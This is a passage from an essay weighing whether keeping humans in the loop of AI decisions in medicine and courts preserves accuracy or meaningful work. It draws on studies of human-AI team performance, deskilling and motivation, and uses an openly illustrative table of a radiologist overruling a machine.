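*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This counts against the hope that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone, which would let us keep people involved without any loss in performance.

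Combinations of people and machines tended to beat either one working alone when the person was better than the machine, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. They also did worse on tasks that involved deciding than on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. The meaning argument is about decisions that a machine makes better, which is where the combinations did badly. They still did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64). Defendants may therefore be better off with a judge who uses good software than with a judge alone, but better off still with the software alone.

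The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and later trials with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 evidently missed most of its potential benefit, perhaps because they used it like a search engine or trusted their first idea.

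A second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), tested decisions about a patient's care rather than diagnosis. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. So doctors don't always lower the model's score, but in this trial they added little to it.

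The Wisconsin court trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed also compared a judge who saw the tool's recommendations with the same judge deciding without them. The recommendations did not make the bail decisions detectably more accurate. But the tool had not proved better than the judge, so this result is poor evidence about what would happen with a tool that was. All of these studies used software far less capable than what is now available. If machines have improved faster than people have learned to work with them, letting a person overrule them probably sacrifices more accuracy now than it did then.

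Working with a machine can also change how well a person decides without it. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload may have contributed. If the doctors' skill did decline, that fits Mill's claim that people lose abilities they don't use. Requiring a human in the loop could then keep doctors in their posts while they slowly lose the skill that made their judgment valuable.

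### Felt meaning and meaning

A person might still find the work meaningful even if she adds little to the result. Psychologists have studied this mostly through motivation and sense of control. In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance But Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with a total of 3,562 participants. Participants did a task such as drafting an email or thinking up ideas, either alone or with a language model, and then did a different task alone.

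The model improved participants' first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When participants moved from working with the model to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average, and their boredom rose by about 20%. Those who had worked alone throughout changed much less.

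The rise in the sense of control suggests people felt less in charge while using the model. The fall in motivation is harder to interpret. Perhaps the model had done the interesting part, or ordinary work felt slow by comparison. If the same thing happened in court, a judge who spent the morning approving sentences produced by a model might find her afternoon trials duller. Requiring a human in the loop could therefore affect work that the requirement doesn't cover. But the participants were paid volunteers doing short tasks with little at stake. Nobody knows whether a judge would react this way, or whether the effect would last beyond an afternoon.

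Data from real workplaces cover longer periods but a different technology. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 countries with figures on industrial robots. Workers in industries that had adopted more robots reported less meaningful work and less autonomy. The differences were small, with a decline of roughly 1% in each for a doubling of robots. Factory robots replace physical work rather than judgment, so these results are weak evidence of how much a doctor or judge would lose.

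These studies measure felt meaning, a person's own report of how worthwhile or absorbing her work is. Most philosophers understand meaning in life as a value that a life can have or lack regardless of what the person reports. A manager might feel important because she signs every dismissal, although she has never changed one. A nurse may wrongly feel, during an exhausting night, that nothing she does matters. Boring work can also be meaningful, since much of the work behind a great achievement is boring.

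How much the evidence matters therefore depends on the theory of meaning. For a subjectivist, it is nearly the right kind of evidence, though a drop in motivation over a few minutes is much less than the loss of something a person deeply cares about. On Wolf's theory, meaning requires two things, and a decline in felt attraction would remove one of them. On Metz's theory, meaning depends on whether the judge still exercises her reason in a way that matters, and a questionnaire about her feelings can't settle that. The studies on deference and accuracy come closer to settling it because they measure what she contributes.

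### How much judgment each arrangement leaves

The degrees of involvement, from deciding with advice down to only setting the rules, differ in how much of the decision is still the person's own. The radiologist's 1,000 scans can illustrate this. She and the machine would disagree about 130 of them if she read each scan by herself. The machine would be right in 90 of these cases and she in 40. If she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, then

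extra errors = times she overrules the machine × (90 − 40) ÷ 130

The table's figures for how often she would overrule it are invented. They are based on the assumption that people object less often once they have seen an answer, and even less often if the answer takes effect unless they step in.

| Degree | What she does | Times she overrules the machine | Overruled rightly | Overruled wrongly | Extra errors |
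|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Reads each scan first, then sees the machine's answer and makes up her mind | 104 | 32 | 72 | 40 |
| Approving | Sees the machine's answer first, then signs or refuses | 26 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Holding a veto | Looks at a few cases and stops those that seem wrong | 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Only setting the rules | Helps decide how suspicious a shadow must be before the hospital acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

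The arrangement that leaves her the most judgment also harms patients most, and the least harmful one leaves her no judgment about individual cases. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to meet the break-even condition just by having her approve the machine's answers. Approval causes fewer extra errors than real decision-making mainly because she decides less, so it probably preserves less meaning too, perhaps only the minimal agency that Danaher attributed to an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation.

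A doctor who can recognise the machine's mistakes would avoid this trade-off. If she overruled it in only 26 cases and was right in 20 of them, she would prevent 20 errors and cause 6, a net reduction of 14. But the hospital would then keep her for the patients' sake and would not need the argument about meaning to justify it.

How often a doctor overrules the machine is an imperfect measure of her judgment. A conscientious doctor may read every scan carefully, agree with the machine each time, and have exercised as much judgment as one who objects. Liu and Xu report a better criterion from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. That theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and that the person take responsibility for that process.

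Under the first condition, the doctor's signature expresses a judgment only if she would have refused to sign had the scan shown that the diagnosis was wrong. It can do so even if she refuses nothing all year. With half an hour for each scan, she can form her own view, but with thirty seconds she can do little more than check that the machine has produced an answer. Since hospitals and courts often buy software to save time, they are likely to cut the time for independent judgment first.

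An employer could measure how many of a machine's errors a reviewer catches by mixing wrong answers in with its real ones, then correcting them before they affect anybody. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check that organisations comply with the AI Act's oversight rule, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button and has attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether she would press the button at the right time.

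Even an experiment of this kind tests only the reviewer's judgment, not how meaningful her work is. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten planted errors may be extremely attentive and still see her job as guarding against something that almost never happens. Airport security staff do similar work, which is useful to passengers but very different from the work of a judge who hears an offender, weighs his life and his crime, and decides what should happen to him.

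Setting the rules may preserve more than the table suggests. A doctor who helps decide when the hospital should call patients back has to weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies, and her choice affects every later patient. That takes more thought than approving one scan, and somebody has to do it even if the machine is very accurate. But a hospital needs only a few people for this, perhaps once a year. The other doctors would lose their role in individual cases and have no say in the rules unless the hospital deliberately shared that work among them.
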